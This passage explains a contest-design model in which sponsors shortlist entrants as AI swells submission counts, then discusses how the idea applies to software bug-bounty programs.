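A sponsor could also decide in advance whose work to look at. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies contests for the best entry, where AI has likewise increased the number of submissions. In the paper's model, the sponsor ranks registrants by ability, admits the top few and announces the ability of the best person it turned away. Those admitted then decide how much work to do.

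Winner-takes-all is the best prize rule in this model, whether the sponsor wants the best top entry or the most total work. A sponsor who wants the best top entry from a very large crowd does best to shortlist only two people. The two are almost equally able, so each has to work hard to have a good chance of winning.

The gain follows from a short formula. Let *m* be the size of the shortlist, and take as the yardstick the performance at which the ablest person's costs would equal the whole prize. In a very large crowd, the best entry reaches on average

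*m* / (2*m* − 1)

of that level. This is 67% with two people, 60% with three and 53% with ten. Without a shortlist it is 50%, so a shortlist of two improves the best entry by a third. The total amount of work stays the same whatever the size of the shortlist, because those admitted work just enough harder to make up for the people excluded.

The proof assumes that each additional unit of performance takes a person the same amount of effort and that the sponsor can rank people accurately. In simulations with quite inaccurate rankings, a shortlist of two still did better than an open contest. The model leaves out the work of reviewing entries, which would be another reason to keep the list short.

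A search for a software flaw needs a longer list of searchers, because even a skilled, hard-working searcher may find nothing. If each searcher independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 51% with two searchers and 97% with ten. Searchers also look for different things, so a short list of people with similar records could leave parts of the code unexamined.

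A shortlist also relies on past results, which newcomers don't have. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, a few newcomers to its program found some of the additional high-value flaws. A strict shortlist would have excluded them, but GitHub's rules would let a newcomer qualify for the higher rates with one critical find.
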